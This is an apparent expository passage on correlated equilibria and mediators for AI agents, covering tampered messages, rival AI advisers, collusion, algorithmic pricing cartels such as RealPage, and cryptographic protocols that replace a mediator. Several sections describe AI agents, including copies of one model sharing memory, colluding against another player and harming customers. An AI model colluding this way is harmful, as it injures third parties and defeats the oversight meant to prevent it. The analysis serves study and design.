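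Tampering can do more harm than any plan the players would knowingly obey. Suppose the mediator in chicken uses the best plan, but an attacker changes every message to the second driver to "go". The second driver trusts the published probabilities, so he expects the first to swerve, and goes. The first still swerves only three quarters of the time, so they crash in the remaining quarter. Welfare is 6.75, lower than the 7.2 of the worst correlated equilibrium. The second driver would eventually become suspicious about never being told to swerve, but could not detect the attack in a single game.

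*Be Careful Who You Trust* gives some evidence on how language models react to corrupted messages, although its experiment had no mediator. Groups of agents that all used the same model played a stag hunt in which they announced their choices one after another. In the main setting, with five agents, choosing "stag" gave a payoff of 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while "hare" always gave 2. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices and had the model write a justification for each reversed choice. The agents didn't know how many of them were corrupted.

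Groups with one corrupted agent succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 12% for groups with four. But the simulator carried out the reversed choices as well as announcing them, so a group with three or more corrupted agents would fail even if every agent originally chose "stag". If the original choices had counted, groups with four corrupted agents would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the reversed actions rather than from agents losing confidence.

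The agents seemed to respond to the messages they read. The probability that an honest agent chose "stag" was about 50 percentage points higher when all earlier public choices were "stag" than when none were, though this correlation does not prove that the messages caused the difference. Researchers would need to alter the messages without altering the agents' actions to learn how much harm a corrupted mediator could do.

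### Rival advisers

Agents may have a choice of mediators, but competition between mediators can undermine coordination. Suppose each driver in chicken has a separate mediator, and both mediators use the best plan but draw their recommendations independently. A driver told to swerve then knows only that the other driver, if obedient, will swerve three quarters of the time. The expected payoff is 5 for swerving and 5.25 for going, so the driver disobeys.

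In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for AI systems that advise large populations. Each adviser has a share of the clients in each role of a game, and clients meet at random. An adviser maximises its own clients' total payoff, and they always follow its advice. If every adviser has clients in only one role, the possible outcomes are the same as the Nash equilibria of the original game. New outcomes become possible only if some adviser has clients in more than one role, so that its clients can meet one another.

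In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. One adviser guides 90% of the clients in each role, and a rival guides the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large adviser tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large adviser recommends cooperation because its clients mostly meet one another, and two of them lose 4 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 8 if both defect.

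This outcome is much better for most clients than universal defection, in which everyone would lose 4. The large adviser's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small adviser's clients lose 0.4. But any one of the large adviser's clients could reduce its loss from 2.3 to 0.4 by ignoring the advice and defecting. The advice therefore violates the obedience constraints, and it works only because Shaki and colleagues assume that clients comply. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment and interests. However, an agent that must put its owner's interests first should not follow advice that makes its owner worse off to benefit the adviser's other clients.

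A larger share of the clients can help or hurt an adviser's clients, depending on the game. In a game that rewards players for choosing the same action as the majority, the larger adviser's clients do better. In a ten-player game that rewards groups of exactly four, an adviser with four clients earns them 12.25 each on average. A rival with five clients earns them about 10 each, because the fifth cannot join the winning group. Shaki and colleagues keep each adviser's share fixed, so they don't show what happens when clients move to the adviser with the better results.

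Advisers that interact repeatedly can reward and punish one another, but they may not know whom to punish, because each adviser sees how its clients' opponents behave but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues propose inspecting one adviser at a time. The inspected adviser occasionally departs from the agreed behaviour at secret, random times. If another adviser is cheating, the two advisers' departures will sometimes coincide and produce a larger change than the inspected adviser could cause alone. Such a change clears the inspected adviser, and the inspection moves on to the next one. If departures are too frequent but never larger than the inspected adviser could cause alone, the others punish that adviser for a while.

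With this kind of punishment, patient advisers can sustain almost any combination of payoffs in which each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. That includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also outcomes that are bad for nearly everyone. Competing sellers' advisers could use the same kind of punishment to keep prices high.

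## Collusion among agents and through the mediator

The obedience constraints only ensure that no player gains by disobeying alone. Players may still compare what the mediator told them and disobey together. The constraints also don't cover effects on people outside the game, so a mediator can satisfy every constraint while helping its players exploit their customers.

### Two players who compare recommendations

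Suppose A, B and C each choose 0 or 1. All three earn 1 if C chooses 0 when A and B match, or 1 when they differ. Otherwise they all earn nothing. The number C needs is the XOR ("exclusive or") of A's and B's choices.

A and B can attack by guessing C's number instead of choosing one themselves. If both attack and guess correctly, they earn 1.8 each and C loses 1. If a guess is wrong, or only one of them attacks, nobody earns anything.

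The mediator draws a random 0 or 1 for A and another for B, tells each its own number, and tells C the XOR of the two. If all three obey, each earns 1. Nobody gains by disobeying alone, since changing one number breaks the XOR relation and attacking alone earns nothing. A and B could agree beforehand to attack together and guess that C will choose 0, but C does so only half of the time, so each would expect to earn 0.9, less than the 1 from obeying.

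Whichever number A or B hears, C is equally likely to have heard 0 or 1. But A's and B's numbers together determine C's, so if A and B share them, they know what C will choose and can attack it every time.

| | A and B, each | C | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone obeys** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **A and B share their numbers, and C doesn't expect it** | 1.8 | −1 | 2.6 |
| **C expects an attack** | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

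In the last row, C has noticed the collusion and switches to the other number. A and B anticipate the switch, and all three end up guessing. A and B then earn less than they would if they had no way to talk, and they would be better off if they could prove to C that they hadn't talked.

A safety margin in the obedience constraints would not have prevented this. A player who disobeys this plan alone already loses a full point.

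### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

A *coalition* is a group of players who deviate together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) calls an equilibrium *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating without leaving one of its members worse off. In a *strongly k-resilient* equilibrium, no member of such a coalition can gain even at the other members' expense. Ordinary equilibria are 1-resilient.

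Whether the XOR plan is 2-resilient depends on whether A and B can talk. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) argues that coalition members will probably communicate, so it makes little sense to call an equilibrium resilient if their communication can destroy it. By that standard, the XOR plan is not 2-resilient.

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) defines two kinds of equilibrium in which no coalition, of any size, has a joint deviation that benefits all its members. In a *strong correlated equilibrium*, the members may pool their recommendations before deciding what to do, but in a *strong coarse correlated equilibrium* they must decide before hearing any. The XOR plan meets the second definition, because A and B can only guess without their recommendations, but it doesn't meet the first.

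*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to prove that a strong correlated equilibrium may not exist. Any plan that sometimes recommends cooperation gives a player a reason to defect alone. If the plan always recommends defection, both players would rather switch to cooperation together. The XOR game has no strong correlated equilibrium either. A and B always do better by attacking once they pool their recommendations, but all three players would rather return to the mediator's plan than keep guessing.

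A *coalition-proof* equilibrium only has to withstand deviations that are themselves stable, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would want to deviate again. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed the idea for Nash equilibria, and Moreno and Wooders extended it to correlated strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof because the joint switch to cooperation is not stable, as each player would then defect. In the XOR game, the guessing is coalition-proof because A and B would attack again if all three went back to the mediator's plan.

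In both games, then, every player would like to leave the coalition-proof equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium at all, even if the players must commit before they hear their recommendations.

#### Making coalitions less profitable

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the temptation to collude instead of eliminating it. Their mediator looks for the distribution that minimises the largest per-member gain any coalition could make, and such a distribution always exists.

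Consider a game of chicken in which each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best correlated equilibrium gives each driver 5.25, so the two could gain 0.75 each by agreeing to always swerve. A mediator can minimise the largest gain from deviating, whether alone or as a pair, by telling both to swerve five times in seven and only one to swerve the rest of the time. This limits the gain to about 0.43 per driver on average. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who hears "swerve" would gain 0.5 by going. A mediator that can only recommend actions has to satisfy the obedience constraints, and among the correlated equilibria of this game, the one with the highest welfare already leaves the pair the least to gain by colluding.

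The measure also assumes that coalitions choose their actions before hearing any recommendations, so it does not detect the problem with the XOR plan. An operator who expects agents to compare messages needs to add a constraint for each combination of recommendations that a coalition might hear.

A linear program can find the distribution that Liu and colleagues propose if the payoff table is small. For large games with short descriptions, even approximating it is NP-hard. Their algorithm is efficient when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players and the links between players nearly form a tree.

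### Agents with the same owner or the same model

If one company owns both A and B, the agents don't have to negotiate. The company can read both recommendations and cares only about the agents' combined earnings. Suppose a successful attack paid A 3 and B 0.6. An independent B would refuse to take part because it earns 1 by obeying the mediator, but a common owner would order the attack because it raises combined earnings from 2 to 3.6. The average gain that Liu and colleagues use fits this case because they assume coalition members can redistribute their earnings.

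If the two agents have the same owner, the mediator's operator can treat them as one player that receives both recommendations and both payoffs. In the XOR game, this would show in advance that the cooperative plan can't work. But the operator has to know who owns each agent, and an owner who wants to attack has a reason to register its agents under different names.

Common ownership does no harm if the coalition includes everyone. An owner of both cars in a game of chicken would make both swerve, which gives a welfare of 12, and wouldn't need a mediator.

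Agents with different owners may also run on the same model. This alone does not reveal C's number, because each copy sees only its own recommendation. The copies might reason to the same guess without communicating, but a shared guess is worth only 0.9. To do better, they need a channel, such as a shared memory or a log that both can read.

Shared reasoning is more dangerous if the mediator's plan is predictable. Suppose the mediator always told all three players to choose 0. Each would earn 1, and nobody could gain by disobeying alone. But A and B would know C's number from the published plan, so two copies of a model could attack C successfully without communicating, if each expected the other to attack too. Randomising the recommendations protects C from agents that only reason alike, but agents that communicate could still collude against C.

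### A mediator that works for a cartel

The XOR plan fails because A and B collude without the mediator's knowledge. A mediator can also organise collusion. In *Mediated Collusion*, Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) study firms that bid for a contract and know one another's costs. The lowest bidder wins the contract at the price it bid. An intermediary recommends a bid to each firm and can penalise those that disobey, for example by ending the collusion so that the firms compete in later auctions. The most the cartel can earn rises with the largest available penalty and with how much information about the bids the auction discloses.

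For example, suppose two firms can do a job at the same cost, and the buyer will pay up to 10 more than that cost. The penalty for disobeying is worth 4. All bids below are amounts above cost.

If the firms agree on who should win, the designated winner can bid 4 while the other bids slightly more. The designated loser could undercut the winner and earn almost 4, but the penalty would cancel the gain. At any higher price, the gain from undercutting would exceed the penalty.

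A mediator can raise the price by keeping the winner's bid secret. It tells the winner to bid 4 half of the time and 8 the other half, and always tells the loser to bid just over 8. If the auction publishes all the bids, both firms obey:

- **The loser** could bid just under 8 and win half of the time, which is worth 4 on average, or just under 4 and win every time, which is also worth 4. The penalty cancels either gain.
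- **The winner**, when told to bid 4, could bid 8 and still win. After the penalty, it would be left with 4, the same as by obeying.

The average price is now 6 above cost instead of 4. Real cartels have used this trick. In one bid-rotation scheme, the designated losers were told what to bid but not what the winner would bid, and the winner sometimes bid far less than they did.

#### Why published bids help the cartel

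Suppose the auction publishes only the winner's name. A designated loser that bids just under 8 then wins half the time and keeps 4 after the penalty. The other half of the time it loses, and nobody finds out that it disobeyed. It gains 2 on average, so the mediator's plan fails.

No other plan can push the price above 4 in this version of the example. Let *h* be the highest price at which either firm ever wins. When the mediator recommends bids of *h* to both firms, only one gets the contract, but each could secure it by bidding slightly less. Together the firms earn *h* by obeying. The payoffs each would get by undercutting while the other obeys add up to almost 2*h* − 4, since only the intended loser would incur a penalty. If *h* is more than 4, at least one firm gains by undercutting. The mediator therefore adds nothing to what the firms can achieve with an open agreement.

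The same argument with a penalty of zero shows that the price falls to cost, however much information the auction publishes. A mediator that can only recommend bids is useless to these two firms. It becomes valuable when they can be punished for ignoring its recommendations, and in practice that punishment usually comes from their future dealings with each other.

A public buyer could make such collusion harder by keeping the losing bids confidential, but outsiders also use published bids to check whether officials favour particular firms.

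#### Hiding how good business is

An intermediary can also help a cartel by withholding other information. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies firms that compete repeatedly on price while a pricing algorithm observes demand or costs and controls how much of this information they receive.

Suppose two firms split the market at an agreed price, and continued collusion is worth 10 to each. A firm that undercuts takes the other's share of today's profit but loses that 10. The share is worth 8 on an ordinary day and 12 on a busy one, so firms that know it is a busy day will undercut each other. If the algorithm doesn't tell them which kind of day it is, and both are equally likely, the share is worth 10 on average, so they expect no net gain from undercutting and have no reason to do it.

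Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the most profitable policy is *upper censorship*, in which the algorithm reveals the lower states precisely and lumps the higher ones together. Prices then respond less to changes in the market and sometimes exceed what a monopolist would charge. Making the algorithm more accurate hurts consumers whenever it would hurt them under a monopoly.

### The consultancy that ran a cartel

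AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, served a cartel of companies that made heat stabilisers, a type of plastics additive. According to European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015), it gave the members a place to meet, collected and shared market data, helped them reach compromises and checked that they kept to the agreement. Hiring an outsider meant that no member had to do this work itself and risk being treated as the ringleader, which might have led to it being denied immunity if it later confessed. The cartel still ended when one member informed on the others.

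In 2009 the European Commission fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand €348,000 for facilitating a cartel (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *EU's Highest Court Confirms Liability of Cartel Facilitators*, 2015). This was about 0.2% of the €173 million in fines for the whole case (K&L Gates, *CJEU Sends Clear Warning to "Cartel Facilitators"*). AC-Treuhand argued that it was not active in the market, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) describes this as the court's first ruling on cartel facilitation. The court found that the consultancy knew it was helping the companies restrict competition and that its work did not amount to "mere peripheral services" (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

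Unlike a mediator that only sends recommendations, AC-Treuhand also collected reports and monitored compliance. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it drew secret bids at random. The case matters to operators of mediators because a company can be liable for a cartel even if it sells nothing in that market.

### Pricing software as a shared adviser

Pricing software can advise many competitors at once. RealPage, for example, sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Department of Justice alleges that the software based its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. It also alleges that built-in rules called "guardrails" overrode the software's usual calculations in ways that tended to raise rents, and that landlords discussed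 their pricing strategies at user meetings.

RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors pointed to a landlord that began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. One landlord's experience does not show how much the software contributed, because rents might have risen without it.

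A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. WSOC-TV notes that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The judgment imposes several restrictions:

- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
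- RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting or overriding a recommendation.
- Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The theory of correlated equilibrium suggests that the right to override a recommendation does little by itself to prevent collusion, since players who are free to disobey still obey when that benefits them. The losing firm in the auction example could also bid whatever it liked. The limits on data are likely to matter more because they reduce what one landlord can learn about another through the software, but they don't prevent competitors from using the same software with public data.

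Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the settlements leave open whether the software broke the law.

#### Where the courts disagree

Two US appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions about hotels that used the same supplier's pricing software. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over hotels in Las Vegas. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit over casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

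The difference was largely about data. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* emphasizes the allegation that the software pooled competitors' confidential information. The lower court had not found that allegation in the Atlantic City complaint, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Third Circuit did, reading the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors'. The plaintiffs also alleged that the hotels followed about 90% of the recommendations, according to a legal analysis on PYMNTS. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove these allegations.

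#### State laws

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to algorithms in any industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitor data to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. Legislators dropped an early draft's ban on pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

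New York's law is narrower and covers only residential rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) describes the state rules as an increasingly complex patchwork.

A mediator that used competing sellers' data to recommend prices to their AI agents would fit California's definition. Its legality would then depend on whether the sellers had agreed to restrain trade. If the mediator also punished sellers that ignored its prices, as the one in the auction example does, it might break the rule against coercion. A mediator that only coordinated delivery routes or landing slots would raise fewer of these questions, unless its recommendations also influenced prices or limited what customers could buy.

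### Whose payoffs count as welfare

Welfare normally means the sum of the players' expected payoffs, and in the auction example only the two firms are players. The mediator raises their combined profit from 4 to 6, so by this measure it increases welfare by half. But the buyer, who values the job at 10 above cost, sees its average gain fall from 6 to 4. If the buyer counts too, welfare is 10 with or without the mediator, because the mediator only moves money from the buyer to the firms.

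Higher prices can also reduce the total gain. Suppose the firms misjudge the buyer, who will pay no more than 7 above cost. At a price of 4, the sale creates a gain of 7. Under the mediator's plan, the buyer refuses whenever the price is 8, so the average gain is 3.5.

An operator who wants to protect outsiders can add their payoffs to the objective of the linear program. Outsiders who make no decisions need no obedience constraints. If they can respond, for example by buying elsewhere, the operator has to include them as players or predict their response. The operator must also decide how much weight to give their payoffs, since an unweighted sum treats a transfer from tenants to landlords as neutral.

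A mediator's operator can't tell from the agents' reports alone whether coordination between them raises welfare. Two delivery companies' agents might ask a mediator to divide a city between them. This would save driving, but it could also leave each customer with only one company to choose from. The operator would need to know what the customers lost, and neither company's agent has a reason to report that.

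## Replacing the trusted mediator with a protocol

The operator of a mediator can rig the draw or leak recommendations. Agents that can't find an operator they all trust may be able to replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. By the end, each agent would know its own recommendation and no more about the others' than a mediator would have revealed. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to an action.

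### Why a public coin toss is not enough

Two drivers in a game of chicken can toss a fair coin over a network. The first driver picks 0 or 1 and sends it as a *commitment*, a locked message that the second driver can't read yet and the first can't change. The second driver then picks 0 or 1 and sends it openly, and the first unlocks the commitment. The toss counts as heads if the numbers match and tails otherwise.

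The outcome can only be a mixture of Nash equilibria, as with a traffic light that both drivers can see, so welfare can't exceed 9.33. Welfare can reach 10.5 only if each driver gets a private message correlated with the other's.

A longer conversation doesn't help two drivers with unlimited computing power. At the end, both have the same record of messages. Each has also tossed private coins, but a driver who knows the record can't learn anything more about the other's tosses from their own. So, given the record, they choose independently, and the outcome is again a mixture of Nash equilibria.

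Encryption removes this limit because it lets the record contain information that only one of the drivers can read in practice. This takes stronger cryptography than public lotteries such as the coin toss, for which *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that a protocol for private recommendations in another version of chicken would also provide *oblivious transfer*, in which a bit reaches the receiver half of the time and the sender doesn't learn whether it arrived. The tasks are similar because a driver can infer the other's action if told to go but not if told to swerve, and the other driver may not know which instruction the first received.

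### Drawing from a shuffled, encrypted list

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed how two agents can replace a mediator in this way. The agents first write the plan as a list of equally likely rows. For the best correlated equilibrium in chicken, four rows are enough:

| First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve |
| Swerve | Swerve |
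| Swerve | Go |
| Go | Swerve |

They then choose a row together, without either of them seeing all of it:

1. The first driver puts the rows in a secret random order, encrypts every action separately and sends the encrypted list. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the second driver that the list contains the right rows without revealing their order.
2. The second driver picks a row at random and copies the first driver's encrypted action from it. The second driver re-encrypts the copy, so that it looks different but still decrypts to the same action, and sends it back with a proof that it came from the list.
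3. The first driver decrypts the copy and learns their own action.
4. The first driver reveals the second driver's action in every row, in the shuffled order, along with the random numbers used to encrypt these actions. The second driver checks them against the encrypted list and reads the action in the chosen row.

Suppose the shuffled rows are swerve–go, swerve–swerve, go–swerve and swerve–swerve, and the second driver picks the third. The first driver decrypts "go". The second driver sees "go, swerve, swerve, swerve", so the third move is "swerve". The second driver's move is "swerve" in three rows, and the first driver's half of each is still encrypted. In two of those three rows, the first driver's move is also "swerve", so the second driver assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first driver being told to swerve, the same as after hearing "swerve" from a mediator.

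Neither driver can rig the draw alone, because the chosen row is random as long as either the first driver shuffles the rows at random or the second picks one at random.

The protocol takes five rounds of messages. The number of re-encryptions is about 1.5 times the number of rows times a security parameter, which sets how hard it is to cheat. With four rows and a parameter of 128, that is 768 re-encryptions, which should take an ordinary computer less than a second. With the same parameter, a list of a million rows would need 192 million. For long lists, the agents could instead use *secure multiparty computation*, general methods for jointly computing a function without revealing the inputs. No implementation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include measurements of the resources needed to replace a correlated-equilibrium mediator with either approach.

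### When an agent quits early

The first driver learns their recommended action before the second learns theirs. If the first driver dislikes it, they could stop then and leave the second without a recommendation. Cryptography can reveal who quit but can't force them to continue, and both drivers still have to play the game.

Dodis and colleagues therefore add a punishment. If one agent quits or gets caught cheating, the other plays the strategy that minimizes the most that agent can get. In chicken, the other driver goes, and the quitter can get at most 2. Continuing is better, since "swerve" is worth 4.67 and "go" is worth 7. The same argument works in every two-player game, because obeying a recommendation is a best response to what the other agent may have been told to do, and a best response always yields at least the punishment payoff.

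The result is a *computational Nash equilibrium*, in which an agent with realistic computing power can gain only a negligible amount by departing from the protocol, for instance by luckily guessing the encryption key.

A threat deters quitting only if the other agent would carry it out. In chicken, the other driver would, because a quitter who expects them to go will swerve, and the punisher then gets 7. In other games, punishing may hurt the punisher too, which can make the threat empty. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, avoid empty threats by using the quitter's worst Nash equilibrium as the punishment, but their protocol covers only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Hubáček and colleagues showed that, in general, two agents can replace the mediator without empty threats only if every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient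 as that agent's worst Nash equilibrium.

Chicken meets this condition, but some games with four or more actions per player do not. In one such game, the only Nash equilibrium gives each agent 2, while a correlated equilibrium gives them 2.25 and 2.53 on average. But one of its recommendations has an expected payoff of only 1.5. An agent that receives it can finish the protocol and then show the other agent its entire record. With no secrets left, they have reason to play the Nash equilibrium, which gives the first agent 2. The other agent could threaten to limit the first agent's payoff to 0, but would then get 0 as well. Releasing both recommendations bit by bit doesn't solve the problem, because the agent reveals its record after both have learned what to do.

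### Letting other agents hide the draw

With more agents, the protocol no longer has to rely on limits to anyone's computing power, because some agents can hide information from others. Suppose two helpers assist the drivers. The first helper shuffles the four rows and replaces every action with a code word that appears only once. It gives each driver the key to their own code words and sends the coded list to the second helper, who picks a row and sends each driver their code word from that row. Each driver can decode only their own action. Neither helper learns the recommended actions, because the first doesn't know which row was picked and the second can't decode the words.

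A dishonest helper could still send false code words, so real protocols duplicate the work. In Wang's *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025), three players prepare separate codes, and two others draw the row and deliver the results. The recipients then have several copies to compare.

Bárány had already proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four players are enough. Françoise Forges extended the approach to games with private information. More recently, Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) showed that four players can reproduce essentially every correlated equilibrium even if all their responses to cheating must be credible.

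Wang's protocol needs a fifth player but also covers plans with irrational probabilities, such as √2/2, which no finite list of equally likely rows can match exactly. An operator who maximises welfare has little use for this, because if all the payoffs are rational, the linear program always has an optimal solution with rational probabilities.

With three players, if A accuses B of sending a false message and B denies it, C can't tell who is lying. C doesn't need to know if the punishment hurts both A and B. *Correlation without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) uses bad Nash equilibria as threats. Players can come arbitrarily close to a correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers if it gives each player more than their worst Nash equilibrium does, and if each player has at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs. Chicken meets both conditions, but two players also need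 a physical device, such as an urn with balls, because they can't produce private correlation by talking alone.

### Colluding and faulty agents

Larger groups may include agents that collude against the rest, and others that are faulty or malicious. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) allows for up to *k* colluding agents with known payoffs and up to *t* agents with unknown goals. The mediator's plan must itself give the colluders no reason to deviate, as in a *k*-resilient equilibrium, and prevent the *t* unpredictable agents from harming the others.

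To replace the mediator, the agents split each secret into *shares*. A few shares reveal nothing, but a larger number determine the secret, much as two points determine a line but one does not. The agents carry out the mediator's computation on the shares, and at the end each agent collects the shares of its own recommendation.

In that last exchange, an agent that has received everyone else's shares may have no reason to send its own. Suppose agents are exchanging shares of a secret. Each agent gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if it alone does, and 0 if nobody does. Abraham and colleagues make the exchange run for a random number of rounds. In each round, the shares contain the real secret with probability *α* and a dummy value otherwise, and the agents can't tell which until they have exchanged shares. If anyone withholds a share, the protocol stops.

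An agent that withholds its share gets 2 with probability *α* and otherwise nothing, while an honest agent eventually gets 1. Honesty is therefore at least as good if *α* is at most 1/2, and at 1/2 the exchange takes two rounds on average. If being the only agent to learn the secret were worth 10 instead of 2, *α* could be at most 1/10, and the exchange would take at least ten rounds on average.

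*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* gives the number of agents such protocols need under different assumptions. The last two columns show the smallest group that can tolerate one self-interested deviator, and the smallest that can tolerate two colluders plus one unpredictable agent.

| Assumptions | Number of agents *n* | *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | *k* = 2, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
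| **Private channels between agents** | More than 3*k* + 3*t* | 4 | 10 |
| **Also known payoffs and a punishment** | More than 2*k* + 3*t* | 3 | 8 |
| **Private channels and broadcasting, with a small error** | More than 2*k* + 2*t* | 3 | 7 |
| **Cryptography, with a small error** | More than *k* + 3*t* | 2 | 6 |
| **Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure, with a small error** | More than *k* + *t* | 2 | 4 |

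The punishment must leave the colluders worse off than the mediator's plan would, even if *k* + *t* agents refuse to carry it out. Broadcasting lets an agent send a message to everyone, with everyone knowing that the others received it too. Cryptography works only against agents with limited computing power. A public-key infrastructure lets agents reliably find out which encryption key belongs to whom. "A small error" means that agents may be able to gain slightly by deviating.

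These thresholds are exact, because for any smaller group there are games in which a mediator can sustain an equilibrium that the agents can't reproduce under the same assumptions. Several of the proofs build such games around *Byzantine agreement*, the problem of getting computers to agree on a decision when some of them send conflicting messages. The thresholds are set by the hardest games, so a smaller group may still succeed in an easier one.

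With 3*k* + 3*t* agents or fewer, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for every game, even with a punishment. If the agents knew which round was the last, some agent could learn the secret before sending its final message, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter it. A three-player protocol that Ben-Porath published in 2003 had a fixed length, so it can't work in general, but protocols of random length achieve its goal.

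All of this assumes that messages arrive on time. On a network with unpredictable delays, an agent can't tell whether a partner has stopped or is just slow. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, show that more than 4*k* + 4*t* agents are enough in this setting without a punishment, which raises the figure of 10 in the table to 13. If a small error is acceptable, 10 agents are still enough. When each agent can leave instructions to punish the others if the conversation stalls, 11 agents are enough for an exact result.

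Private channels can also allow the collusion that a mediator was meant to prevent. In the XOR game, the mediator's plan works only while A and B can't compare their numbers, and a protocol that lets them exchange private messages allows them to do so. In *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, Lepinski, Micali and colleagues designed protocols that give coalitions no extra power, but these depend partly on physical channels. Agents that meet only over the internet can't use devices such as sealed envelopes and ballot boxes.

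*Lower Bounds* acknowledges that its protocols move trust from the mediator to a public-key infrastructure, but argues that agents who keep forming new groups online may find that easier than hiring a mediator each time.

### What a protocol cannot decide

A protocol draws faithfully from whatever list the agents give it. In chicken, it would work correctly with a list whose only row is "first driver goes, second driver swerves", which gives the second driver a payoff of 2. The agents still have to agree on how much each agent's payoff counts, and someone has to compute the plan. The results on colluding and faulty agents also cover only games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. They don't show how to replace a mediator that gives advice step by step.

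A protocol also cannot verify that private reports are true. Suppose three agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether their sum is odd. If one of them reports the wrong number, the protocol gives everyone the wrong answer. That agent can reverse it to get the right one, while the others remain misled. Abraham and colleagues point out that a trusted mediator has the same problem. Signed documents can prove some reports to either a protocol or a mediator.

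Agents can also use a protocol to carry out a plan that harms outsiders. The two firms in the auction example could draw the winner's secret bid of 4 or 8 themselves, then open the encrypted record after the auction to check that both had obeyed. They would still need a way to punish disobedience, but they would not need a consultancy like AC-Treuhand, which regulators could investigate and fine.
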